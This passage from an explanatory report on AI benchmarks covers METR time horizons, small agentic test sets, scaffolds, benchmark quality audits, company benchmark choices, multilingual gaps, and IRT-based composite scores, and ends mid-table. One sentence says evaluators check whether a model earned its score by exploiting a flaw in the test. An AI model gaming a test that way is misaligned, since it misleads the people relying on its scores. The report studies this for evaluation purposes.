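chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

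If a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and *b* is 1, it has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour one. It reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person less than two and a half minutes. The four-hour figure would seriously mislead a benefits office that needs 99% reliability. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but not a 99% one, because estimating it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

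A 50% chance of success is also an average across tasks, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

#### The tasks and the latest values

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the task set in use until the November 2026 update. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and come from the existing collections RE-Bench and HCAST and a group of shorter software problems. METR designs them to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check, so they meet the three conditions for an agentic test.

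Values have risen quickly. In the table, the figure for GPT-5 is METR's. Two more come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a METR researcher. The fourth comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes it from the news site The Information.

| METR result published | Model | Task length completed half the time |
|---|---|---:|
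| August 2025 | GPT-5 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about one working week |

The Opus 4.6 estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the interval was so wide because the task set had few very long tasks, METR had often guessed how long those tasks would take humans, and the benchmark was nearly saturated. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also describes the set as nearly saturated, only weeks after METR had enlarged it. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

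The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its full title also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The tasks as well as the models therefore changed between the 12-hour figure and the working-week figure.

#### How far to trust the trend

METR's original trend had horizons doubling every 196 days, or about seven months, and METR (2026) got the same figure when it used results from its enlarged task set for the newer models. Faisal's article gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, which means growth of about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at the original rate. Newsroom America attributes a four-month doubling time to the original chart, so a reader of that article wouldn't know that the estimated pace had changed.

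The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual horizon values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested, the doubling time could be wrong as well.

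Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling on the chart can hide periods when progress was easier or harder.

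#### METR's caveats about other work

METR warns that time horizons are often misread. They measure how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run on its own, and agents usually finish much faster than people. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so an experienced employee may need far less than eight hours for an eight-hour task. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can automate every job, because most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score.

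In follow-up work on other fields, METR found similar exponential trends in time horizons but very different levels. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If a model has a 40-hour horizon for software, a horizon a hundred times shorter in another field would be 24 minutes. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of with an automatic check.

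Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's results suggest. Naam compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's results through another capability index. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since Naam did not compare the companies' figures with METR's direct measurements. The direction of the gap is consistent with METR's own findings on messy work.

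An adviser who is told that "AI can now do a week of human work" should add at least four qualifications: the AI succeeds half the time, the tasks are software-related, they have a clear goal, and the week is how long they would take someone new to the project.

### Few tasks, high costs and the software around the model

Agentic benchmarks tend to be small because each task takes so much work to build. According to a commenter on the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, researchers spent several years of working time just measuring how long people take on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and the set of times is still incomplete. Among Wang and colleagues' 43 benchmarks, one for machine learning research has 19 tasks and one for reproducing scientific results has 45.

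Small test sets have wide margins of error. If a model solves half of Cybench's 39 hacking challenges, its score has a 95% margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. The margin for the same score on MMLU's 14,042 questions would be less than one point.

Repeating the tasks reduces the margin of error only modestly. Suppose a benchmark has 40 tasks, and the model always solves a third, never solves a third and solves the rest half the time, much like GPT-5 near its horizon. One run of each task gives a margin of 15.5 points. Six runs, the number METR uses, reduce it to 13.2, and endless repetition would reduce it only to 12.7, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the set. Spending the same 240 runs on 240 different tasks would reduce the margin to about 6 points, but would require writing 200 more tasks.

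Comparing two models task by task is a cheaper remedy. Abbas and colleagues recommend it because some tasks are hard for every model, and the comparison removes that shared variation. If one model solves 24 of 40 tasks and another solves 18, treating the scores as independent gives a difference of 15 percentage points with a margin of error of 22, which could easily be chance. If the first model also solved all 18 of the tasks the second did, the margin shrinks to 11 points and the difference is probably real. Analysts can make this comparison only if the evaluator publishes results for each task.

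Running the tests is slow as well. A METR evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which should take a day but usually takes at least one to two weeks. Equipment breaks, tasks need repairs, and reviewers have to check whether the model earned its score by exploiting a flaw in the test. Abbas and colleagues report that volunteers who add benchmarks to Inspect Evals often limit a trial to $100 or to 10–20% of the tasks. In a set the size of Cybench, 10–20% is four to eight tasks. If an agent fails them all, someone has to read the logs to find out whether the model was too weak or a tool was broken.

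The score also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and feeds the results of each action back to it. On the few coding benchmarks where Wang and colleagues could compare them, including SWE-bench, agents using the OpenHands scaffold did better than those using SWE-agent, especially on tasks of medium complexity. A different commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that METR found no significant difference between its own scaffolds and the commercial ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. But METR's confidence intervals are wide enough that it could have missed a considerable difference.

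Evaluators also differ in how much help they give each model. METR tries out scaffolds on a small group of practice tasks, chooses a suitable one and fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability. The maintainers of Inspect Evals do not tune the setup for each model, so that all models face the same conditions, though Abbas and colleagues concede that a standard prompt may suit some models better than others. METR's approach comes closer to measuring the most a model can do, which is what a security minister needs to know. If a company reports 70% on an agentic benchmark and an institute reports 60% for the same model, the gap may come entirely from the scaffold.

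## Choosing benchmarks by who made them

To judge a benchmark properly, someone has to get its code running, read a sample of its questions and check the answers, often with an expert's help. Getting the code running is slow in itself. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 benchmarks on the safety of language models, and two testers spent more than 220 hours trying out the 27 public code repositories, or about four hours per tester for each repository. At that pace, one person would need ten weeks to try out the code for a hundred benchmarks, before checking any answers.

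Judging a benchmark by its maker's reputation takes less work than evaluating the benchmark itself. A well-known group has a reputation to protect, and curators expect it to publish its data, its code and baseline scores for comparison with new results. It also helps if everyone uses the same tests. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) argues that a few widely used benchmarks make results easier to compare and reproduce as the number of developers grows.

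These are good reasons to look at well-known benchmarks first. But a preference for credible sources, like the one in Inspect Evals' guide, lets people choose a benchmark by reputation without inspecting it. That works only if well-known benchmarks are reliably better.

### What audits of quality found

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford study, scored 24 benchmarks on 46 good practices, such as involving experts in the design, providing working code and naming a contact person. The researchers gave priority to commonly used benchmarks. A benchmark earned 15 points for each practice it followed fully, 10 for each it followed partly, 5 for each its makers only mentioned and 0 otherwise.

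Quality varied widely even among these benchmarks. MMLU averaged 5.5 points, the lowest score of all, while GPQA averaged 11.0. Developers routinely reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality, and AISI's Inspect included both. A curator who chose benchmarks by reputation would also have accepted both.

The benchmarks did worst on implementation, averaging 6.2 points, compared with 10.8 for design. Seventeen of the 24 had no easy way to reproduce the original results, and four more had one for only some of the results. Fourteen came with no indication of how much a score might vary by chance. Established benchmarks therefore often lacked something curators would need to check them.

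These scores are two years old, and some benchmark owners may have fixed the faults since. The scoring gave every practice equal weight, so a missing contact person lowered a benchmark's score as much as missing error margins. The researchers did not examine whether the questions measured the right thing. They concentrated on popular benchmarks, so their results don't show whether obscure ones are better or worse. Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), a policy brief on the study, advises policymakers to encourage anyone who relies on a benchmark to state how good it is.

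A later and much larger audit, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), found similar gaps. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmark papers from six leading conferences. Acceptance at such a conference is a mark of reputation, yet only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. These percentages are approximate because, when a second expert reviewed a sample of the papers, the two reviewers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

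At least 27% of the benchmarks included tasks that their makers had chosen because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can handle awkward numbers.

Chu and colleagues tested the effect of fame more directly. They measured each benchmark's adoption by its citations per day, and its authors' prominence by the highest h-index among them (a researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each). Adoption and prominence had a correlation of 0.71. Prominence did not correlate significantly with any measure of code quality. Only 39% of the benchmarks ran without changes, and users who repair the others in different ways may publish incomparable scores under the same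 benchmark's name.

Prominent researchers may also have better ideas, which would explain some of the citations. Tidy code does not guarantee correct answers, and with 27 repositories, the study may have been too small to detect a modest link between prominence and code quality. Benchmarks from higher-ranked universities did have code that was easier to maintain, so institutional reputation was somewhat informative. Company involvement made no detectable difference to citations or code quality.

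### The benchmarks in companies' 2025 announcements

Curators often find benchmarks in companies' announcements of new models. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 leading developers highlighted in press releases and blog posts in 2025. The developers, seven American or European and four Chinese, highlighted 231 different benchmarks across 139 model releases.

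The developers' choices overlapped little. Most of the benchmarks (63.2%) were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most common benchmark, AIME 2025, was missing from more than half of the announcements, and the tenth most common was missing from three-quarters. Some of this variety is reasonable, because a video generator needs different tests from a coding model. But a policymaker comparing two announcements will often find few benchmarks that appear in both.

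Developers also disagreed about what the shared benchmarks measure. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning or agent abilities, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". An analyst who copies a company's heading along with its score may therefore put the result in the wrong category.

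#### Who wrote them

Baack and colleagues looked up where the benchmarks' authors worked:

| Authors' affiliation | All benchmarks | Published in 2025 | Published in 2025, highlighted by Western developers | Published in 2025, highlighted by Chinese developers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Industry | 43.9% | 49.3% | 64.5% | 46.2% |
| Academia | 39.0% | 33.0% | 27.9% | 45.4% |
| Non-profit | 10.1% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
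| Government | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | – |
| Independent, other or unspecified | 6.4% | 10.9% | – | – |

These are shares of authors, so a benchmark with a hundred authors counts for far more than one with three. "Industry" also includes companies that don't build frontier models. The 64.5% is therefore not the share of benchmarks that AI developers made for themselves.

Of the 231 highlighted benchmarks, 36 (16%) were made wholly or partly by a developer that then used them to present its own model. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. Just over half of the 36 were published in 2025. Such benchmarks made up about 29% of the highlighted benchmarks published that year, compared with 10% of the older ones.

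Baack and colleagues see this as a growing trend, and they may be right, but a single year of announcements isn't enough to establish one. A company can highlight its own benchmark the day it is finished, while a university's benchmark may need a year or two to become known. Companies may also stop mentioning their own benchmarks after a launch or two. Either pattern would make the newest benchmarks look more company-made than older ones in any given year, even if companies' share wasn't growing.

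#### What they tested

Agentic benchmarks were becoming more prominent. All 12 of the highlighted benchmarks for planning a series of steps dated from 2025, as did seven of the 13 for using tools. The highlighted maths benchmarks included 14 published in 2024 and eight published in 2025. Over the year, announcements also mentioned agentic abilities more often, and maths, coding and general knowledge less often. A curator who follows announcements will therefore choose more agentic tests over time, even without deciding to prefer them.

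None of the 231 benchmarks addressed safety or bias, though the exact count depends on the definition. The announcements included no test of resistance to prompt injection, in which hidden text hijacks a model, or of how models portray race or gender. However, two benchmarks concern health advice, including whether it is safe, and the popular SimpleQA tests factual accuracy, which Prandi and colleagues would probably have counted under hallucination.

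Companies usually publish safety results in model cards, the technical documents that accompany a release. The study left these out, so the absence of safety results from its sample is not evidence that companies skip safety tests. But an analyst who collects benchmarks only from announcements will have none on discrimination to show a regulator who asks about hiring.

The study covers one year and 11 developers. One researcher assigned the benchmarks to categories, though the co-authors reviewed the choices and discussed doubtful cases. Errors in the categories could affect the findings on agentic tests and maths, but not the 63.2% or the 38.5%, which are simple counts.

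Criticism seems to have had little effect on what companies highlighted. More than 60% of mentions of Humanity's Last Exam came after FutureHouse published its doubts about the answers in July 2025. MMLU was at the bottom of the Stanford ranking but was still the tenth most popular benchmark overall and the most popular for fully open-source models.

### How "general knowledge" became mostly science

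Nearly three-quarters of the announcements highlighted at least one of the five most popular benchmarks for general knowledge and reasoning. Baack and colleagues broke down these benchmarks by subject. The last column below is the sum of their figures for science, maths, computing and engineering, excluding medicine where they list it separately.

| Benchmark | Largest subject | Science, maths, computing and engineering |
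|---|---|---:|
| GPQA Diamond | Chemistry, 47% | 100% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Maths, 41% | 82% |
| MMMU (questions with images) | Engineering, 26% | 49% |
| MMLU-Pro | Maths and physics, 11% each | 48% |
| MMLU | No single subject given | 33% |

If a model improves by 20 points in maths and not at all in anything else, its score on Humanity's Last Exam will rise by about 8 points and its MMLU-Pro score by about 2. A briefing that describes both as tests of general knowledge would report a large advance or almost none, depending on which score it cited.

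The benefits office would learn little from any of the five benchmarks. It needs a model that knows welfare rules and can apply them to a muddled account of someone's circumstances. Across all five, 7.3% of the questions concern law, and many of those in MMLU concern American law.

The makers' aims explain part of the slant. Humanity's Last Exam emphasised maths because its makers considered the subject a good test of deep reasoning. MMMU and MMLU-Pro aim to track progress towards "Expert AGI", an AI system that matches at least the top tenth of skilled adults at a wide range of mental tasks. Convenience probably matters too, since maths and science questions are easier to mark than history essays. The subject counts alone can't show how much of the slant comes from these causes and how much from the makers' own training.

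### Languages and needs outside rich countries

A health ministry in Kampala might want to know whether a model can answer patients' questions in Luganda. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) counts 56 medical benchmarks, of which 45 use English and 17 use Chinese. Arabic, Hindi, Portuguese and other languages with hundreds of millions of speakers each appear in only two to six. The ministry would have to rely on English results without knowing whether they apply to Luganda.

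Benchmark production is also concentrated in a few countries. Cebrian and colleagues attribute 83% of the benchmarks in one registry to the United States, China and the United Kingdom. That figure is rough, because they had an AI model guess where each author worked and the registry favours English-language projects. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that even among 2,024 papers with non-English benchmarks, China, India, Germany, the UK and the US produced at least 40%. English was still the most common language, because many of the benchmarks included it alongside others.

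The number of speakers explains only part of the neglect. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, found as many published AI models for Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, as for Igbo, with about 31 million. This comparison counts models, but benchmarks were also concentrated in a few languages.

#### Thin testing and translated questions

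Benchmarks can cover a language but test only a few kinds of task in it. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks covering 219 languages. The ten languages with the most digital resources typically had benchmarks for 14 kinds of task, while most of the 160 with the fewest had them for one to three. For the least-resourced group, translation and simple classification made up more than half of the testing, and safety made up about 1%.

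Many of these tests are translated from English, which makes scores comparable across languages but keeps the original subject matter. A question about American history in Luganda tests whether a model knows American history and can read Luganda, but the ministry needs to know whether the model understands how Ugandans describe malaria symptoms.

Scores can change considerably depending on whether questions are written locally or translated from English. *MultiLoKo* (2025), which introduces a benchmark in 31 languages, reports differences of up to 22 points for the same model.

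Wu and colleagues also compared benchmark results with people's ratings of models. For Chinese, results on a locally written exam correlated with the ratings at 0.68, while results on translated English tests correlated at 0.47 and 0.49. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) points out that the comparison doesn't control for the models' general strength, so it is weaker evidence for local tests than it appears.

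The two large surveys examined different collections and counted differently, so their figures on how common translation is seem to disagree. Wu and colleagues found that 61.4% of benchmarks were not translated, while Uppadhyay and colleagues found that 56% of their entries were translated. Uppadhyay and colleagues counted each combination of dataset and language, so one English test translated into 40 languages adds 40 entries.

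#### What companies leave out

Local benchmarks exist, but companies rarely report them. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that 35% gave no result on any multilingual dataset. The rest included almost no benchmarks written in African and Indian languages. Only four releases reported safety tests in languages other than English. A curator who trusts a benchmark only after a leading developer has used it may therefore exclude Luganda benchmarks for a long time.

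English results can hide large differences between models. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tests models by having them translate text through a sequence of languages. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model overall, averaged 93.0 out of 100 on well-resourced languages and 79.4 on poorly resourced ones, where the next-best model scored 64.4. Newer models may do better, but the ministry's choice of model could matter far more than English results would suggest.

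The opposite mistake is to treat a missing score as a missing ability. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) warns that the capability gap in a field can seem large mainly because few people have tested models in it. An adviser should write "not tested" where a score is missing.

### Prominence, self-interest and copying

A benchmark may get attention because its makers are famous, because a developer wants to show off its model, or because other curators have already chosen it. These reasons are easy to confuse, and any of them can mislead a curator who relies on reputation.

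| Effect | What happens | How an analyst can check |
|---|---|---|
| Prominence | People notice a benchmark because they know its makers | Have reviewers judge sample questions without seeing who wrote them |
| Self-interest | A developer designs or highlights tests on which its model does well | Look up independent results on benchmarks the developer left out |
| Copying | Curators choose what others have chosen | Ask where each source found the benchmark, and whether the tests share questions |

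Prominent benchmarks may be of poor quality, and their questions also spread across the web and into training data. Uppadhyay and colleagues found signs of leaked questions in 45.5% of the model-language pairs they tested on MGSM, a well-known set of translated maths problems, compared with 0% on MILU and 1% on INCLUDE, two newer benchmarks. The benchmarks' age may explain as much of this difference as their fame, and the test for leaks is less reliable in languages with few resources.

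Developers' self-interest seems to affect which scores they publish more than whether those scores are accurate. The research organisation Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight models, each from a different developer, with scores from its own runs. The largest gap was 2.8 points, and none of the gaps was statistically significant. For the seven models whose developers had reported their own scores, the published scores averaged about one point higher than Epoch AI's, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison covered only one benchmark and would not have detected an inflation of two or three points on any one model.

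A developer can mislead readers with accurate scores by reporting only the benchmarks that favour its model. Suppose two models are equally good on average, but the gap between them varies across benchmarks with a standard deviation of 5 points. If one developer runs 20 benchmarks and announces only the five with the most favourable gaps, it can expect to show an average lead of about 6 points.

A developer's benchmark doesn't always favour its own model. Google, for example, placed third on its own benchmark, Humanity's First Exam. Refusing all developer-made benchmarks would also leave a labour ministry without GDPval, which OpenAI made. It makes more sense to keep such benchmarks, disclose who made them, and look for independent runs.

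Copying is hard to see across all the announcements because most of the benchmarks appeared in only one developer's. It becomes visible when someone makes a shortlist. Of the 231 benchmarks, 55 were used by at least three developers and only 17 by at least six. Requiring use by at least six developers therefore excludes more than 90% of the benchmarks, and those that remain resemble each other. Nine of the 15 most popular test maths, wholly or in part. Three of the 15 also share questions, because MMMLU is a translation of MMLU and MMLU-Pro is an extension of it.

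Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks reused some data from earlier ones. Ratings of benchmarks can also reward popularity. The score in *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) depends partly on the number of capable models with reported results.

Copying could concentrate attention even if every benchmark were equally good. Cebrian and colleagues simulated a field in which newcomers usually pick an existing benchmark and strongly favour the popular ones. When nobody created new benchmarks, a single test ended up with nearly all the users. Adding new benchmarks prevented this, while discouraging people from using worn-out tests made little difference. The researchers built the preference for popularity into the model, so the simulation can't show how strong copying is in practice. Concentration also collapsed at a puzzlingly low rate of benchmark creation, which would have added only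 about one new benchmark over a full run.

A rule against conflicts of interest would not have excluded Humanity's Last Exam, the ninth most popular benchmark of 2025, because neither of its makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, sells a frontier model. A curator concerned about whether its answers were correct, or about maths making up 41% of it, would have had to read the questions.

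## Combining benchmarks into one score

Policymakers often want one number for how capable a model is, so analysts combine benchmarks into a composite score. The simplest composite is an average. The analyst has to choose the weights, and equal weights are also a choice. If two of three equally weighted benchmarks test maths, maths makes up two-thirds of the score.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) averaged benchmark scores to compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. For recent models, they used four agentic benchmarks picked by "personal taste and popularity" and rescaled each so that the best model got 100. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had a higher average than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, though the researchers still preferred Fable for their daily work.

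Rescaling each benchmark so that the best model gets 100 points also changes the benchmarks' weights. If the best model scores 20% on a hard benchmark and another scores 10%, the weaker model gets 50 points. If they score 96% and 86% on an easy benchmark, the weaker model gets about 90. The same 10-point gap lowers the weaker model's score about five times as much on the hard benchmark.

Averaging doesn't work when models have been tested on different benchmarks. A score of 80% on an easy benchmark can't be compared directly with 40% on a hard one. This problem comes up whenever newer benchmarks replace saturated ones.

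### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) deals with this by estimating the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. In its simplest version,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

where *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher than difficulty, it is 73%, and if it is two units higher, 88%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.7.

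A computer searches for the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task that best reproduce the recorded successes and failures. If every model has attempted the same tasks, the simplest version of this method ranks the models in the same order as their average scores. It becomes useful when they have attempted different tasks, because a model that solves 40% of very difficult tasks can get a higher ability than one that solves 80% of easy ones.

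More elaborate versions of IRT also estimate how sharply each task separates strong models from weak ones. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluators should state their theory of capability, points out that two models with the same accuracy can then get different ability scores because they failed different tasks. Choosing between an average and IRT therefore partly determines what "capability" means.

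Psychologists developed item response theory for exams that large numbers of people take, whereas AI benchmarks often test only a few dozen models on thousands of tasks. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions based on six popular benchmarks. Some standard estimation methods couldn't handle the largest datasets. Faster methods could, but their rankings were sometimes unreliable when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

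### The Rosetta Stone method

IRT needs results for every task, and companies often publish only a total. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the formula to whole benchmarks:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

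The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark by linking them through other models whose benchmarks overlap with theirs. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark. A newer model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on a hard one, and the newest scores 88% on the hard one but was never tested on the easy one. If *α* is 1 for both benchmarks, a score of 88% puts a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty. The old model is therefore two units below the newer one and four units below the newest.

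Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because those models do little to link the benchmarks together. GPT-4 received a combined score of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65, and the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version with different units, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

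A single number per model predicted benchmark scores fairly well, explaining an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The predictions were less accurate for models with uneven strengths. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, an image benchmark, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

#### Checks for score-chasing

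A company that trains its models for particular benchmarks, or reports only its best results, could raise its place on the scale without building a more capable model. To check for this, Ho and colleagues labelled a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight AI companies had ever reported a score on it. They then estimated each model's capability twice, once using nine of these benchmarks and once using ten others, all published in 2024 or later.

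Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that companies had reported, equivalent to two to three months of frontier progress. Random splits of the benchmarks produced a gap at least that large about 22% of the time. The researchers therefore found no clear evidence of score-chasing, but they couldn't rule out an effect large enough to matter. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, so a distortion of 0.12 could change their order.

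The researchers also dropped benchmarks at random 100 times to see whether the estimated pace of progress depended on a few of them. The median estimate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as before, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64. But every subset came from the same collection, and Epoch AI prefers to include benchmarks that are economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. If the collection has too much maths, most random subsets will too. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards maths and reasoning. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight, though the questions would be the same.

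### A hard test and a missing ability

Item response theory (IRT) can correct for how hard a benchmark set is, but not for abilities the set never tests. In a hypothetical example, model A is better at software, model B is better at handling benefit claims, and other models' results have already established how difficult the tasks are.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score on ordinary software tasks (difficulty 1) | 73% | 50% |
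| Score on hard software tasks (difficulty 3) | 27% | 12% |
| Ability estimated from either software set | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Score on claims tasks (difficulty 1) | 27% | 73% |
| Ability estimated from ordinary software and claims tasks, weighted equally | 1.0 | 1.5 |

A curator who picks hard software tasks will report much lower scores than one who picks ordinary ones, but IRT estimates the same abilities from either set. Adding the claims tasks reverses the models' ranking. The analyst could not have predicted this from the software tasks alone, because both models' results fit the formula perfectly. More software tasks would only have made the estimates more precise, so the benefits office would have been more confident when it bought the wrong model.

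The same problem arises when a curator would never choose some kind of benchmark. A version of item response theory with a separate ability for each domain would show the two models' different strengths, but it would still need claims tasks to estimate the second ability.

A single number predicts benchmark scores as well as it does because real abilities tend to rise together. Leaving a domain out of the combined score is therefore unlikely to put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, but it could easily reverse the order of two models released a few months apart, and policymakers often ask about such models.

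#### Kimi K3 on four scales

Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of benchmarks can matter. When Moonshot AI announced the model in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, none tested cyber skills, and scaling01 considered none a serious test of maths. In Epoch AI's early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, Kimi K3 ranked behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

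The UK and US institutes tested the cyber skills that were missing in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models.

| Composite | What it contains | Kimi K3's position |
|---|---|---|
| Cloutier and colleagues | Four agentic benchmarks, weighted equally | Ahead of Claude Fable 5 |
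| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, analysed by scaling01 | 58% agentic tasks and short coding problems | About 1.5 months behind the US frontier |
| ECI, estimated by scaling01 | Early results from Epoch AI and Moonshot AI | About 5 months behind |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Cyber tasks only | Well below the latest frontier models |

The ECI figure is scaling01's own estimate from a handful of benchmarks. The institutes' IRT score for Kimi K3 is also less certain than their scores for other models, because it comes from one benchmark with 41 tasks. Even so, the four composites would give a policymaker very different impressions of the same model.

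### Fitting the tasks to the model

Analysts can also avoid tests that are too hard or too easy by giving each model tasks near its own level. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task, the amount of information the result gives about the model's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 50%. A hundred tasks that a model solves half the time measure its ability about as precisely as 650 tasks that it solves 96% of the time.

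Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, built a procedure on this principle, which they call dynamic boundary evaluation. It has four steps:

1. Run a pool of tasks on nine reference models, 40 times each, and keep the tasks that at least one model passes between 20% and 80% of the time.
2. Use the simplest version of IRT to estimate the difficulty of each task.
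3. Test a new model one task at a time, each time choosing the task that would be most informative given the results so far.
4. If the new model turns out to be stronger or weaker than all nine, build new tasks that it passes about half the time. Then run those on the nine reference models to place them on the same scale.

For instruction-following, the program makes a task harder by adding constraints to a simple request, such as a length limit. The nine models' abilities ranged from −1.25 to 0.96. A new model, Falcon-H1R-7B, had an estimated ability of 1.38 on the original tasks, which were too easy to measure it well. The estimate rose to 1.76 after the program added about 50 tasks that suited it better, which raised the model's predicted odds of success on any given task by almost half.

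The nine reference models are small by frontier standards. If a task suits a frontier model but all nine fail it every time, their results can't show how difficult it is. A version for frontier models would need much stronger reference models, which the developers would have to replace regularly.

The procedure also makes raw percentages useless to policymakers, because every model should score about 50% on the tasks fitted to it. Models can be compared only by their ability estimates, and only within one type of task. The researchers keep a separate scale for each of their four categories, which include following instructions and resisting pressure to agree with the user. Adding harder or easier tasks can extend a scale's range but can't change which ability it measures.

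### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI, the US institute, uses IRT to compare American and Chinese models. On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, was about eight months behind the frontier. It had tested the model on nine benchmarks in five domains:

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
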